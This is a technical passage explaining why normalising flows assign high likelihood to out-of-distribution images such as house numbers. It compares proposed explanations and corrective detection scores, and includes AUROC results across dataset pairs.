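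Almost none of the pairs here are ranked correctly, although the averages alone don't show this. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem bound the share of correctly ranked pairs with Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a random quantity strays far from its mean. If the OOD data's log-likelihood is higher by μ on average, and the variances of the two sets of log-likelihoods add up to σ², the share is at most σ²/μ². In the first row of the table, μ is 1,152 and the variances are 1,536 and 96. The share is therefore at most 1,632/1,152², or about 0.12%, which means the AUROC is at most about 0.0012.

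The quadratic approximation by Nalisnick and colleagues, of which the previous section gave the version for a simplified Glow, leads to the same number by another route. Around a point x₀, its general form is

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\log p]-\mathbb{E}_P[\log p] \approx \nabla \log p(x_0)^\top(\mu_Q-\mu_P) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{Tr}\!\left[\nabla^2 \log p(x_0)\,(\Sigma_Q-\Sigma_P)\right]$$

where μ and Σ are the means and covariance matrices of the two sources. The first term vanishes if the means are equal, which Nalisnick and colleagues assume. For SVHN and CIFAR-10 the means of individual pixel values differ by at most 38 of the 256 brightness levels. The second term, the source of the earlier formula, multiplies the curvature of the log-density, which is negative near a peak, by the difference in variance. In the first row of the table, the curvature is −1 and the difference in variance −0.75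 in each dimension, which makes ½ × 3,072 × 0.75 = 1,152 nats in favour of the OOD data. The approximation is exact here because the log-density of a normal distribution is quadratic.

The two accounts can disagree for other distributions. For example, a collection of plain black and plain white images has a very large pixel variance but almost no entropy. The quadratic formula uses measurable variances, but it holds only near x₀. The entropy relation holds wherever its terms are finite, but nobody knows the entropy of CIFAR-10. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem did not measure the entropy of CIFAR-10 or SVHN, because entropy is hard to estimate in high dimensions. They inferred from CIFAR-10's greater visual complexity that its entropy is higher.

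Since the relation is an identity, it would hold for any pair of datasets and any model. It explains inversion only if the difference in entropy is large enough to outweigh the divergences. Kim and Yoon provide indirect evidence. They prove that if one adds independent Gaussian noise of variance σ² to the OOD data, the advantage of the ID data is at least

$$\frac{D}{2}\log\!\left(e^{2H(Q)/D} + 2\pi e\,\sigma^2\right) - H(P) - \mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,p)$$

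This lower limit rises with the noise. In the first row of the table it equals (D/2)·log(0.25 + σ²), which becomes positive when σ² exceeds 0.75, the point at which the noisy OOD data become wider than the ID data. The experiment described earlier, which added faint noise to house numbers, gave a result in the predicted direction. But coupling layers also struggle to predict noise from neighbouring pixels, so the noise probably raised the divergence as well as the entropy. The experiment cannot separate the two effects.

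### Density depends on the coordinates

Le Lan and Dinh's objection applies even when OOD inputs do fall where the density is low. A nonlinear change of coordinates can alter how inputs rank by density, although a change of unit cannot, because it divides every density by the same factor.

Let x have density 2x between 0 and 1, so that values near 1 are the most common. Now describe the same data by y = x³. A program can convert x to y and back without losing anything. Because dy/dx = 3x², the density of y is

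$$p_Y(y) = \frac{2x}{3x^2} = \frac{2}{3x}$$

| x | y = x³ | Density of x | Density of y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.2 | 6.67 |
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 1.0 | 1.33 |
| 0.9 | 0.729 | 1.8 | 0.74 |

The density of x rises with x, but the density of y falls as y rises, so ranking the data by density gives opposite orders for x and y. Two detectors could both model the data perfectly, one using x and the other using y, and each flag the 5% of the data with the lowest density. The first would flag values of x below 0.22, and the second would flag values of x above 0.97.

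Le Lan and Dinh start from a principle: with unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible model, an anomaly detector should reach the same verdict in any continuous, invertible coordinates. Whether a photograph shows something unfamiliar is a fact about its subject, and the file format should not change it. They then prove that density thresholds violate this principle as badly as possible. For almost any score s(x) one might want, there are coordinates in which the density of each point equals its score. One only has to replace a single coordinate by

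$$z_D = \int_0^{x_D} \frac{p(x_1,\dots,x_{D-1},t)}{s(x_1,\dots,x_{D-1},t)}\,dt$$

With p = 2x and s = 2/(3x), the integrand is 3t² and the result is x³, as in the example. With s = 1, the result is x² and the density becomes 1 everywhere. No density threshold can then separate some points from others. Checking whether a point lies in the typical set doesn't help either, because all points have exactly the average log-density.

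Requiring a particular distribution, such as the standard normal that flows use as their base, does not help either. In two or more dimensions, Le Lan and Dinh construct a map that swaps any two chosen points without changing the distribution. The map rotates a small region around the point midway between them. The rotation is a half-turn at the two points and decreases to zero at the region's edge. An outlier far from the origin can thus swap places with a point near it, and the transformed data still follow a standard normal distribution. Matching the base distribution therefore does not determine which images a flow maps to its dense part.

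Le Lan and Dinh argue that even if nobody cubes the pixels, their values already depend on choices made without anomaly detection in mind, including the sensor's response to colour, the camera's processing and the shrinking of photographs to 32 × 32. In their example, which uses ordinary pixel coordinates, most pixels are nearly black and about one in a thousand is white. The white pixels fall in a range of colours a thousand times smaller than that of the black ones, so the two groups have the same density. A density threshold that accepts the black pixels therefore accepts the white ones too, although a person would pick out the white ones at once.

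The proof shows that density alone cannot define what is unfamiliar, but not that pixels are a bad choice of coordinates for a given task or that ordinary image processing changes many rankings. The maps in the proof exist for every desired score, including absurd ones, so they are little evidence of how strongly a real camera distorts densities.

The entropy relation shows why the likelihood difference depends on the coordinates. An invertible, smooth map leaves the Kullback-Leibler divergences, which measure how much two distributions differ, unchanged, as Zhang, Liu and colleagues note in their analysis of flows, but it changes the entropies of continuous data. The dependence on coordinates therefore comes from the entropies, which are also the part of the likelihood difference that can cause inversion.

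### Estimation error

All these arguments could hold even for a perfect model. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath think that real models fail because they estimate the density wrongly. They argue that nobody would expect to draw a house number from the distribution behind CIFAR-10, however many images they drew, so house numbers lie outside its support (the set of images to which it gives positive density). A perfect model would give house numbers a density of zero and every CIFAR-10 photograph a positive density, so its AUROC would be exactly 1. If so, the high likelihoods that Nalisnick and colleagues measured must be errors of the model.

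The argument from coordinates also fails for images outside the support. An invertible change of variables multiplies each density by a finite factor, so an image with zero density still has zero density and cannot rank above an image inside the support.

Flows fit training data well and generate plausible images, but a nearly perfect fit does not rule out inversion, as the mixture of two Glow models in the previous section showed. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath count images to work out how small an error can cause inversion. Suppose there are one million possible ID images, all equally probable, and 10,000 possible OOD images. If a model moves 1% of the probability from the ID images to the OOD images, each ID image has a probability of 0.99 in a million and each OOD image has 0.01/10,000, or one in a million. Every OOD image is then more probable than every ID image, but the log-likelihood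 of the ID images has dropped by only 0.01 nats, and 99% of the images the model generates are still ID. With only 100 possible OOD images, an error of 0.01% has the same effect.

The example requires far fewer possible OOD images than ID images. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath consider this plausible for house numbers and digits because there are fewer possible smooth images than textured ones. In a single-coloured image, for example, the first pixel determines all the others. Their explanation relies on much the same contrast as the entropy account, since a source with fewer possible images tends to have lower entropy. The two accounts differ on whether the true density of the OOD images is high or zero.

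Maximum likelihood training makes this kind of error more likely. The loss grows without limit as the density of a training image approaches zero, but barely rises when the model spreads a little probability too far. A flow such as RealNVP cannot exclude house numbers completely, because its base density is positive everywhere and its layers never multiply by zero or infinity, so every image gets a positive density. If the supports really are separate, some estimation error is unavoidable, although it could be made smaller.

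Experiments on real images show that the models contain errors that matter. Kirichenko and colleagues changed only the masks or the internal networks of RealNVP, and this reversed whether clothing or digits received the higher density on average. The two versions were trained on the same data, so at least one must be wrong. But this does not show that the intuitive order is correct, because a perfect density model of clothing images might still assign higher density to digits.

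### Whether the two sources overlap

The dispute depends on whether OOD images lie within the support of the ID data. Those who explain inversion by the typical set assume that they do. Le Lan and Dinh assume a positive density everywhere. The entropy relation requires only that KL(Q‖p) be finite, which is a weaker condition. If the model were perfect and the supports were separate, this divergence would be infinite and inversion would be impossible. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem therefore accept that poor fit may be part of the explanation.

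Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath admit that their own assumption is "untestable", since no finite collection can show that an image is impossible. They defend it by deriving consequences of overlap that they find implausible, such as that no detector could separate house numbers from CIFAR-10 perfectly. That consequence does follow, but it is weak support for their assumption because the unavoidable error can be tiny. The two normal distributions in the first row of the table overlap everywhere, yet a detector that checks whether the radius is above or below 40 would make a mistake less than once in 10¹⁰⁰ images.

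Another consequence is that a wrong model can detect OOD images better than the true one. To show this, they treated a Glow trained on CIFAR-10 as the true source of the data, so they knew the true density exactly. A second Glow, trained briefly on 40,000 images sampled from the first, fitted those data worse, at 3.67 bits per dimension against 3.45. But with CelebA faces as OOD data, it reached an AUROC of 0.98, against 0.96 for the true density. When the sources overlap, there is no reason to expect the true density to be the best possible score.

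Le Lan and Dinh object to the assumption of separate supports because the slightest Gaussian noise on the ID images makes their density positive everywhere. But a positive density can still be negligible. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of one brightness level, and a house number differs from every possible noise-free ID image by at least ten levels in each of its 3,072 values. Its log-density is then at least ½ × 10² × 3,072 = 153,600 nats below the peak of the noise around a single image. For noisy ID images, the average shortfall is at most about 18,600 nats, of which 1,536 come from the noise and at most 17,035 from the spread of probability over the 256^3,072 possible noise-free images. To reverse this order, a change of coordinates would have to alter the relative scale of the two regions by a factor of about 10¹⁹ in every dimension. In practice, therefore, the distance between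 the OOD images and anything the ID source could produce matters much more than whether their density is exactly zero.

This makes the estimation account more convincing for house numbers than for subtler shifts. A photograph of inked skin may differ from a clean one in only a few pixels, and a supposedly clean archive may contain some inked photographs. It is then hard to argue that the two distributions have separate supports, and the true density of a smooth, evenly inked patch could be higher than that of textured skin.

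The two sides disagree about what a better model would achieve. If estimation error causes the inversion, a density model that learned the support accurately would fix it, but if the inversion reflects the true density, a better fit would make the wrong ranking more reliable. An experiment by Wang and colleagues shows that the second case can occur. They trained a variational autoencoder on CIFAR-10, treated it as the true source and made outliers by setting half of its random code to zero. Under this source, the outliers had a higher likelihood than normal samples. They then trained an autoregressive model and an energy-based model on 80,000 normal samples. Energy-based models learn densities only up to a constant factor, and this type had ranked house numbers correctly in earlier work. Both models correctly gave the outliers a higher likelihood, but the energy-based model separated the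 two groups much less than the true source did. A model can therefore be wrong to give outliers a low likelihood. However, the source was artificial, and the test can't be repeated on photographs because nobody has access to their true density.

### The best test is a ratio of densities

If the densities of both sources were known, there would be no dispute about the best detector. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result in statistics, the test that catches the most OOD inputs at any given rate of false alarms flags x when the ratio

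$$\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}$$

exceeds a threshold. Here p is the true density of the ID data and q that of the OOD data. This is why a wrong model can beat a perfect one: its errors may happen to bring its density closer to the ratio p/q.

Scott and Blanchard (2009) show in *Novelty detection* that a detector that uses p alone and flags inputs with low density is the best test if q is constant, meaning that all possible inputs are equally likely to occur as novelties. For images, a constant q means that every pixel value is random and independent of its neighbours, like the static on an old television. A density threshold is therefore ideal for detecting static, but a hospital does not expect to find static among its skin photographs.

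In the example with ID variance 1 and OOD variance 0.25, the logarithm of the ratio is

$$\log\frac{q(x)}{p(x)} = 2{,}129 - 1.5\,\|x\|^2$$

The best test flags points close to the origin, where p is highest. If the OOD data had a variance of 4 instead, the best test would flag points far from the origin, so no single threshold on the density works for both cases.

The ratio also avoids the problem with coordinates, because a change of variables multiplies p and q by the same factor, which cancels. In the example y = x³, a constant density for y corresponds to a density of 3x² for x, and dividing 2x by 3x² gives the 2/(3x) found before. Choosing coordinates for a density threshold therefore amounts to choosing q implicitly. Le Lan and Dinh agree with Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath that a detector's designer has to state which anomalies the detector should find.

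Data can sometimes replace the guess. Scott and Blanchard assume that a share π of the new, unlabelled inputs is novel. The density of the mixture, divided by p, is

$$\frac{(1-\pi)\,p(x)+\pi\,q(x)}{p(x)} = (1-\pi) + \pi\,\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}$$

A hospital could train a classifier to tell its clean archive from this month's photographs. If some of the new photographs carry ink, an ideal classifier's score rises with q/p, where q is the density of inked images and p the density of clean ones, so it ranks all images in the same order as the best ink detector. The method works even where p is high, but it becomes less accurate as novelties become rarer, and it is trained only on the kinds of novelty that have already arrived.

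Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath prove that if the OOD distribution q is unrestricted, then for practically any score calculated from a single input, some q different from the ID distribution produces exactly the same scores as the ID data, which gives the detector an AUROC of 0.5. For example, moving every point of a two-dimensional standard normal distribution onto the diagonal line, without changing its distance from the origin, leaves the points' densities under the original distribution unchanged, along with any scores based on typicality. Deep SVDD also reduces an image to one number. It detects only those unfamiliar images that its network maps to unusual distances from the centre, so it also relies on an assumption about what an anomaly looks like.

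## Scores that correct the likelihood

The density of OOD images is unknown, so nobody can calculate the ideal ratio q(x)/p(x). Researchers have proposed scores that keep the trained model and correct its likelihood, each based on a different assumption about what makes an image unfamiliar. With CIFAR-10 as ID data and SVHN as OOD data, most of these scores raise the AUROC from below 0.1 to 0.8 or more in at least one test. Several also lower the AUROC on dataset pairs that the plain likelihood ranks correctly.

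### Likelihood ratios and compressed files

One approach replaces q with the density p₀ of a second model. The detection score is then

$$S(x) = \log p_0(x) - \log p(x)$$

Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, train p₀ on damaged copies of the ID images. They assume that an image consists of a background part x_B and a meaningful part x_S, and that the two are independent, so their log-densities add up. Replacing 10% to 20% of the pixel values with random ones should destroy the meaningful part but preserve the general statistics of the background. If both models give the background the same density, it cancels:

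$$S(x) \approx \log p_0(x_S) - \log p(x_S)$$

The image tests of the ratio used PixelCNN++, an autoregressive model. When the model was trained on images of clothing, an image's log-likelihood had a correlation of 0.85 with its share of black pixels. Replacing the likelihood with the ratio raised this model's AUROC for detecting digits from 0.089 to 0.994. For a model trained on CIFAR-10, it raised the AUROC for detecting SVHN images from 0.095 to 0.930. The gain was smaller on bacterial DNA, where the OOD inputs came from newly discovered classes of bacteria and the AUROC rose only from 0.626 to 0.755.

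Ren and colleagues chose the noise rate using a further set of OOD images, such as pictures of letters for the clothing test. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) adds that the user must first discover the background statistics and then train a model of them. The two models may also model the background differently. Kim and Yoon applied the ratio to a residual flow trained on MNIST digits and got an AUROC of 0.087 on Fashion-MNIST clothing, compared with 0.979 for the plain likelihood.

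In 2020, Schirrmeister's group proposed a likelihood ratio that uses a general model, trained on a broader range of images, as its second model. This assumes that the general model covers any unfamiliar images. Osada and colleagues found it the most consistent of the earlier corrections they tested, with an AUROC above 0.60 on every OOD set. With CIFAR-10 as ID data, its AUROC was 0.94 on CelebA but only 0.75 on SVHN and 0.62 on photographs of living rooms.

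A file compressor can also take the place of the second model. Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, subtract the length L(x) of the losslessly compressed image, in bits per dimension, from the negative log-likelihood in the same unit:

$$S(x) = -\frac{\log_2 p(x)}{D} - L(x)$$

The correction assumes that the compressor acts as a universal model, which gives an image probability 2 to the power of minus its compressed file length in bits. Both models give a simple image a high likelihood, so the subtraction removes this advantage.

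The AUROC depends heavily on the choice of compressor. For a Glow trained on clothing and tested on digits, it was 0.997 with FLIF, 0.841 with PNG and 0.493 with JPEG 2000. On CIFAR-10 against SVHN, JPEG 2000 gave the highest AUROC, 0.974, and PNG the lowest, 0.787.

### How a ratio can spoil a correct ranking

The entropy relation from the previous section shows what a ratio changes. For images from a source Q, the average score is

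$$\mathbb{E}_Q[S] = \mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,p) - \mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,p_0)$$

The entropy H(Q) cancels, which removes one cause of inversion, but the score now also depends on how well the second model fits each source. If that model fits the OOD images much worse than the ID images, the OOD images can score lower on average.

The following invented figures, in bits per dimension, illustrate this for the compressor:

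| Flow trained on | Image | Flow | Compressor | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | Photograph (ID) | 3.4 | 4.6 | −1.2 |
| Photographs | House number (OOD) | 2.4 | 3.0 | −0.6 |
| House numbers | House number (ID) | 2.1 | 3.0 | −0.9 |
| House numbers | Photograph (OOD) | 3.6 | 4.6 | −1.0 |

With the flow trained on photographs, the correction works, because the house number now has the higher score. With the flow trained on house numbers, the plain likelihood already ranked the images correctly, with 3.6 for the photograph and 2.1 for the house number. The correction reverses this ranking because the compressor subtracts 1.6 bits more from the photograph than from the house number, and the flow's gap was only 1.5. This can happen because a flow that has learned to predict pixels from their neighbours also predicts unfamiliar photographs fairly well, often better than a general compressor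 does.

Serrà and colleagues trained their models only on CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, so they did not test the reverse case, with SVHN as ID data. When Osada and colleagues did, the complexity score had an AUROC of 0.08 with CIFAR-10 as OOD data. Kim and Yoon obtained 0.53 on the same pair with Glow and 0.99 with a residual flow.

Results for CelebA against SVHN disagree just as much. *The Signal in the Noise* (Bomatter, Geary and Gouk, 2026) reports 0.08, whereas Kim and Yoon report 0.80 with a residual flow and 0.97 with Glow. All three results used PNG, so the differences must come from the flows or from how the images were prepared.

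### Typicality and combinations of statistics

The typicality test flags likelihoods that are unusually high as well as those that are unusually low. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, apply it to a batch of M images:

$$S = \left|\; \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} -\log p(x_m) \;-\; \hat H \;\right|$$

Here Ĥ is an estimate of the entropy, calculated as the average negative log-likelihood of the training images. To set the threshold, the researchers score many batches drawn from held-out ID images. They assume that OOD images have a different average likelihood from ID images.

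Larger batches make the test far more sensitive. With a Glow trained on CIFAR-10, it flagged 42% of batches of two house-number images and 100% of batches of ten, but only about 1% of ID batches. All images in a batch have to come from the same source, because averaging hides a single unusual image, such as one inked photograph among nine clean ones sent to a clinic.

When a Glow model was trained on CelebA, CIFAR photographs had almost the same distribution of likelihoods as faces, so no batch size would have helped. Nalisnick and colleagues consider this overlap a more fundamental limitation than inversion, because a two-sided threshold can't separate two groups whose likelihoods coincide.

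For single images, the test can also reverse a correct ranking. Suppose CIFAR-10 photographs average 3.5 bits per dimension, an ID photograph of a plain blue sky has 2.3 and an unfamiliar face has 3.7. The plain likelihood correctly ranks the face as less familiar than the sky. The typicality score is 1.2 for the sky and 0.2 for the face, so the test flags the sky first. Bomatter and colleagues observed this on real images, where the CIFAR-10 photographs with the highest typicality scores were simple ones with plain backgrounds.

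Another version uses only the flow's output z and measures how far its length is from the typical radius √D, on the assumption that OOD images land away from this radius. Osada and colleagues found that their flow mapped images of house numbers to almost exactly this radius, so the AUROC was 0.48. They attribute this to two effects that happened to cancel, with unfamiliar content pushing z outwards and simplicity pulling it inwards.

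Density of states estimation (DoSE), which Morningstar's group published in 2021, combines several statistics. For flows, these are the log-likelihood and its two parts, the base log-density and the log-determinant. DoSE fits a one-dimensional density k_j to the values of each statistic T_j on the training images and adds up the results:

$$S(x) = -\sum_{j=1}^{3} \log k_j\bigl(T_j(x)\bigr)$$

DoSE assumes that an OOD image has an unusual value on at least one statistic. Its sum also treats the three statistics as independent, although the log-likelihood is the sum of the other two. In the tests by Bomatter and colleagues, DoSE reached 0.80 on CIFAR-10 against SVHN but only 0.43 on CIFAR-10 against CelebA. It too gave high scores to ordinary photographs that were very simple.

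Osada and colleagues instead fit a mixture of three Gaussians to the joint distribution of compressed size and base log-density. With a residual flow, they report 0.999 for CIFAR-10 against CelebA, whereas Kim and Yoon obtained 0.405 with the same method on the same pair of datasets. The two groups used different compressors, JPEG 2000 and PNG.

### Ensemble variance and intrinsic dimension

Choi, Jang and Alemi (2018), in *WAIC, but Why?*, train several models from different random starting weights and penalise disagreement between them. Their score is the Watanabe-Akaike information criterion (WAIC), where low values mean "unfamiliar":

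$$\mathrm{WAIC}(x) = \mathbb{E}_\theta[\log p_\theta(x)] - \mathrm{Var}_\theta[\log p_\theta(x)]$$

The mean and variance are over five models. The assumption is that models trained on the same data agree on familiar images and disagree on unfamiliar ones.

Choi and colleagues found WAIC's good results puzzling. When they fitted an ensemble of Gaussians to data from a high-dimensional Gaussian, WAIC was highest at the origin, so it should accept images mapped too close to the origin. Yet with Glow, WAIC separated SVHN from CIFAR-10 with an AUROC of 1.000.

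Other groups have not reproduced this performance. Nalisnick and colleagues say they could not replicate it, Osada and colleagues report 0.75 for the same pair, and Bomatter and colleagues report 0.33. In Bomatter's ensemble, the variance was about the same for ID and OOD images, and the group suspects that its newer type of flow gives more stable likelihoods than Glow. Ren and colleagues obtained 0.22 on clothing against digits.

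The formula also depends on the unit of the log-likelihood, because the variance is in squared units. If five models give a CIFAR-10 photograph an average log-likelihood of −7,430 nats with a standard deviation of 300, the variance is 90,000 and dominates the score. In bits per dimension, the average is −3.49 and the variance is 0.02, so the variance barely affects the score.

Kamkari and colleagues (2024) add a measure of volume. Their local intrinsic dimension counts the directions in which the model's images can vary around x. For a flow, it is the number of singular values σ_i of the inverse map's Jacobian that exceed a small threshold τ:

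$$\mathrm{LID}(x) = \#\{\, i : \sigma_i\bigl(J_{f^{-1}}(z)\bigr) > \tau \,\}$$

A singular value measures how much the image changes when z moves in one direction. If most are tiny, the region around x is extremely thin and can hold very little probability even where the density is high. The detector assumes that inverted OOD images lie in such thin regions, so it accepts an image only if both its likelihood and its intrinsic dimension are high. It misses any OOD image for which both are high. It also needs the full Jacobian, which Bomatter and colleagues consider too computationally demanding for the newest flows.

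### Ten pairs compared

Kim and Yoon tested six corrections to the likelihood on the same residual flows that gave the plain-likelihood AUROC values listed earlier. An asterisk marks an AUROC below that of the plain likelihood. "Mixture" is the method of Osada and colleagues, and "noise" is Kim and Yoon's own.

| ID / OOD | Complexity | Typicality, likelihood | Typicality, radius | Ratio (Ren) | Mixture | Noise |
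|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 / SVHN | 0.794 | 0.887 | 0.934 | 0.851 | 0.892 | 0.992 |
| CIFAR-100 / SVHN | 0.733 | 0.878 | 0.923 | 0.795 | 0.855 | 0.936 |
| CelebA / SVHN | 0.800 | 0.949 | 0.941 | 0.446 | 0.933 | 1.000 |
| CIFAR-10 / CelebA | 0.625* | 0.363* | 0.378* | 0.702 | 0.405* | 0.983 |
| Fashion-MNIST / MNIST | 0.881 | 0.770* | 0.207* | 0.972 | 0.849* | 0.921 |
| SVHN / CIFAR-10 | 0.991* | 0.994* | 0.990* | 0.964* | 0.993* | 1.000 |
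| SVHN / CIFAR-100 | 0.989* | 0.989* | 0.983* | 0.942* | 0.990* | 0.999 |
| SVHN / CelebA | 0.998* | 0.999* | 0.999* | 0.996* | 0.996* | 1.000 |
| CelebA / CIFAR-10 | 0.574* | 0.608 | 0.597 | 0.183* | 0.685 | 1.000 |
| MNIST / Fashion-MNIST | 0.341* | 0.969* | 0.006* | 0.087* | 0.992 | 1.000 |

The first five corrections all improve on the plain likelihood when SVHN is the OOD data, where inversion was worst, and all lose a little when SVHN is the ID data. The losses are much larger on MNIST against Fashion-MNIST, where three of the five reverse a nearly perfect ranking. With Glow instead of the residual flow, the same three stay above 0.90 on this pair, but the ratio falls to 0.11 on SVHN against CIFAR-10. An operator therefore could not choose a correction without knowing both what kind of OOD image to expect and how the particular flow behaves.

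### Noise scaled by similarity

Kim and Yoon's method is the only one in the table that never does worse than the plain likelihood. It builds on their finding that faint noise on OOD images lowers their likelihood enough to correct the ranking. Since a detector does not know which images are OOD, the method adds noise to every image and uses a pretrained network to decide how much:

1. Before any test images arrive, ResNet-152, a classifier pretrained on ImageNet, computes the features of every ID training image. The method caps unusually large activations and stores the results.
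2. For a new image x, it computes the cosine similarity between its features and each stored set, and keeps the highest value, λ.
3. It adds independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of (1 − λ)α to every pixel value, where α is 0.4 for the residual flow.
4. The flow computes the log-likelihood of the noisy image x′, and the detection score is −log p(x′).

On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, an image with a similarity of 0.95 receives noise with a standard deviation of 0.02, or about five of the 256 brightness levels. An image with a similarity of 0.70 receives noise with a standard deviation of 0.12, or about 31 levels, so its likelihood falls much more.

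None of the other corrections uses a pretrained network, so the comparison in the table is uneven. Kim and Yoon therefore ran two controls. One scored images by the similarity λ alone, without a flow. The other discarded the image after step 2 and gave the flow only Gaussian noise, with a standard deviation set by λ and a smaller α of 0.1.

| ID / OOD | Full method | Noise without the image | Similarity without a flow |
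|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 / SVHN | 0.992 | 0.994 | 0.995 |
| CIFAR-100 / SVHN | 0.936 | 0.946 | 0.953 |
| CIFAR-10 / CelebA | 0.983 | 0.988 | 0.989 |
| Fashion-MNIST / MNIST | 0.921 | 0.944 | 0.945 |

On the other six pairs, all three scores are at least 0.998. Similarity alone matches or beats the full method on nine of the ten pairs and trails by 0.0003 on the tenth.

Kim and Yoon conclude from the noise control that entropy, more than content, determines how a flow ranks images. But a simpler explanation is also possible, because the only information about the image that reaches the flow is λ. If the flow's likelihood falls steadily as the noise grows, ranking images by likelihood is the same as ranking them by similarity. In that case, the pretrained features do most of the detecting, and the flow converts the similarity into a likelihood. With the flow unchanged, replacing ResNet-152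 with smaller versions of the same network also moved the full method's AUROC on clothing against digits between 0.86 and 0.96.

Kim and Yoon do not claim to beat similarity alone. They reply that these features already separate most of the pairs almost perfectly, so the flow cannot improve the result. To test a weaker signal, they drew λ at random from normal distributions with a mean of 0.65 for ID images and 0.60 for OOD images, and a standard deviation of 0.05 for both. Similarity alone then had an AUROC of 0.76. The full method, using the same random values to set the noise, reached 0.82 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and 0.78 on CelebA.

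The flow did add information here, but SVHN was the ID data in all three cases, and the likelihood alone already has an AUROC of at least 0.995 on these pairs. Adding noise based on a poor similarity signal therefore made a nearly perfect detector much worse. Testing weak similarity on CIFAR-10 against SVHN, where the flow's own ranking is wrong, would be more informative.

On MNIST digits with 15 kinds of corruption, such as fog, blur and rotation, the two scores differed by no more than about 0.02. The full method was slightly ahead on most corruptions that change an image's entropy, and similarity was ahead on most geometric changes, such as scaling.

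### Testing the flow's output for normality

Bomatter and colleagues examine the individual numbers in z instead of the likelihood. They use a continuous normalising flow, which gradually transforms an image into its output z along a path that a neural network determines. For ID images, a perfect flow produces outputs that follow a standard normal distribution. The 3,072 components of each output should therefore look like independent draws from a one-dimensional standard normal distribution, and a statistical test can check this on a single image.

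This can catch outputs that pass the radius test, such as one whose components alternate between 1 and −1. Its length is exactly √3,072 and its base density is that of a typical sample, but the sequence clearly does not look like random draws from a normal distribution.

The first of two statistics, the Anderson-Darling statistic, compares the sorted components z₍₁₎ ≤ … ≤ z₍D₎ with the standard normal distribution function Φ:

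$$S_{AD} = -D - \sum_{i=1}^{D}\frac{2i-1}{D}\Bigl[\ln\Phi(z_{(i)}) + \ln\bigl(1-\Phi(z_{(D+1-i)})\bigr)\Bigr]$$

It is large if the components have the wrong mean, variance or shape of distribution. The second statistic looks for repeating patterns. It splits z into frequencies and divides the standard deviation of their power by the mean power:

$$S_{CV} = \frac{\sigma_{\text{power}}}{\mu_{\text{power}}}$$

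This ratio is about 1 for independent normal values. In the alternating example, all the power is in one frequency, which gives a ratio of about 55. The method converts each statistic to its rank among held-out ID images, scaled to between 0 and 1, and uses the larger of the two ranks as the detection score.

Bomatter and colleagues trained one flow each on CIFAR-10, SVHN and CelebA, and used the other two collections as OOD data:

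| ID / OOD | Complexity | Typicality | DoSE | WAIC | Normality test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 / SVHN | 0.782 | 0.790 | 0.802 | 0.332 | 0.946 |
| CIFAR-10 / CelebA | 0.615 | 0.421 | 0.432 | 0.450 | 0.671 |
| SVHN / CIFAR-10 | 0.729 | 0.954 | 0.984 | 0.745 | 0.986 |
| SVHN / CelebA | 0.884 | 0.995 | 0.997 | 0.736 | 0.996 |
| CelebA / CIFAR-10 | 0.224 | 0.688 | 0.717 | 0.609 | 0.910 |
| CelebA / SVHN | 0.077 | 0.656 | 0.776 | 0.449 | 0.986 |

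The normality test scores highest on five of the six pairs and nearly matches the best score on the sixth, and it requires neither a pretrained network nor a second model. On CIFAR-10 photographs with 19 kinds of artificial corruption, its AUROC averaged 0.85, compared with 0.78 for DoSE, 0.69 for typicality and 0.59 for the plain likelihood. Its AUROC was lowest for changes in contrast (0.60) and fog (0.64).

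The test assumes that OOD images leave irregularities in z that these two statistics can detect. The theory guarantees only that the outputs of an OOD source as a whole do not follow the standard normal distribution, so a single OOD image can still pass on both statistics. The test also flags some ID images, because the flow fails to turn large areas of plain background into noise and leaves their outline visible in z. Many industrial photographs show a part on a plain background, so this fault could matter in a factory.

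The operator can set the method's false alarm rate using only ID images, if some of them are reserved for a second calibration step. The proven bound is loose with 5,000 calibration images. For a nominal rate of 5%, it guarantees with 95% confidence only that the actual rate stays below about 20%. On CIFAR-10 test images, the measured rate was close to the nominal one.

### Small images and resizing

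Nearly all of this evidence comes from small everyday images. The ten pairs and the normality test used images of 32 by 32 pixels. Osada and colleagues also tried their mixture on ImageNet photographs of 224 by 224 pixels, but only against artificial noise images. None of the image experiments described here used medical or industrial photographs.

How researchers prepare the images can also decide the result. Bomatter and colleagues cite a detector based on a diffusion model, another type of image generator, that had an AUROC of 0.999 with CIFAR-10 as the ID set and CelebA as the OOD set when researchers enlarged the CIFAR-10 photographs to the size of the CelebA faces. When they shrank the faces instead, the AUROC fell to 0.502. Enlarging had blurred the CIFAR-10 photographs, and the blur alone was enough to tell the two collections apart.

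## Flows trained on features instead of pixels

A flow can model the output of a pretrained network instead of an image's pixel values. The network φ, often one trained on ImageNet, turns an image x into a list of features h = φ(x). Its weights stay fixed, and the flow f learns the density of the features of ID images by maximum likelihood. The detection score is

$$S(x) = -\log p_Z(f(h)) - \log\,\lvert\det J_f(h)\rvert, \qquad h = \varphi(x)$$

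The Jacobian determinant accounts for the flow but not for the feature extractor φ, which usually has no inverse. The score therefore measures how rare the features are, not the density of the image itself.

Training a flow on features largely stops it from gaining likelihood by predicting pixels from their neighbours. Many networks average their last feature maps over all positions, so the flow has no neighbouring pixels to copy from. A network trained to recognise objects also responds to shapes and parts, which contribute little to the likelihood of pixels.

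The disadvantage is that the detector can react only to what the network encodes. Two images with the same features receive the same score, however different they look. If training has made the network insensitive to colour, for example, purple ink on skin may barely alter its features, and even a perfect density model would then miss the ink.

### The same images as pixels and as features

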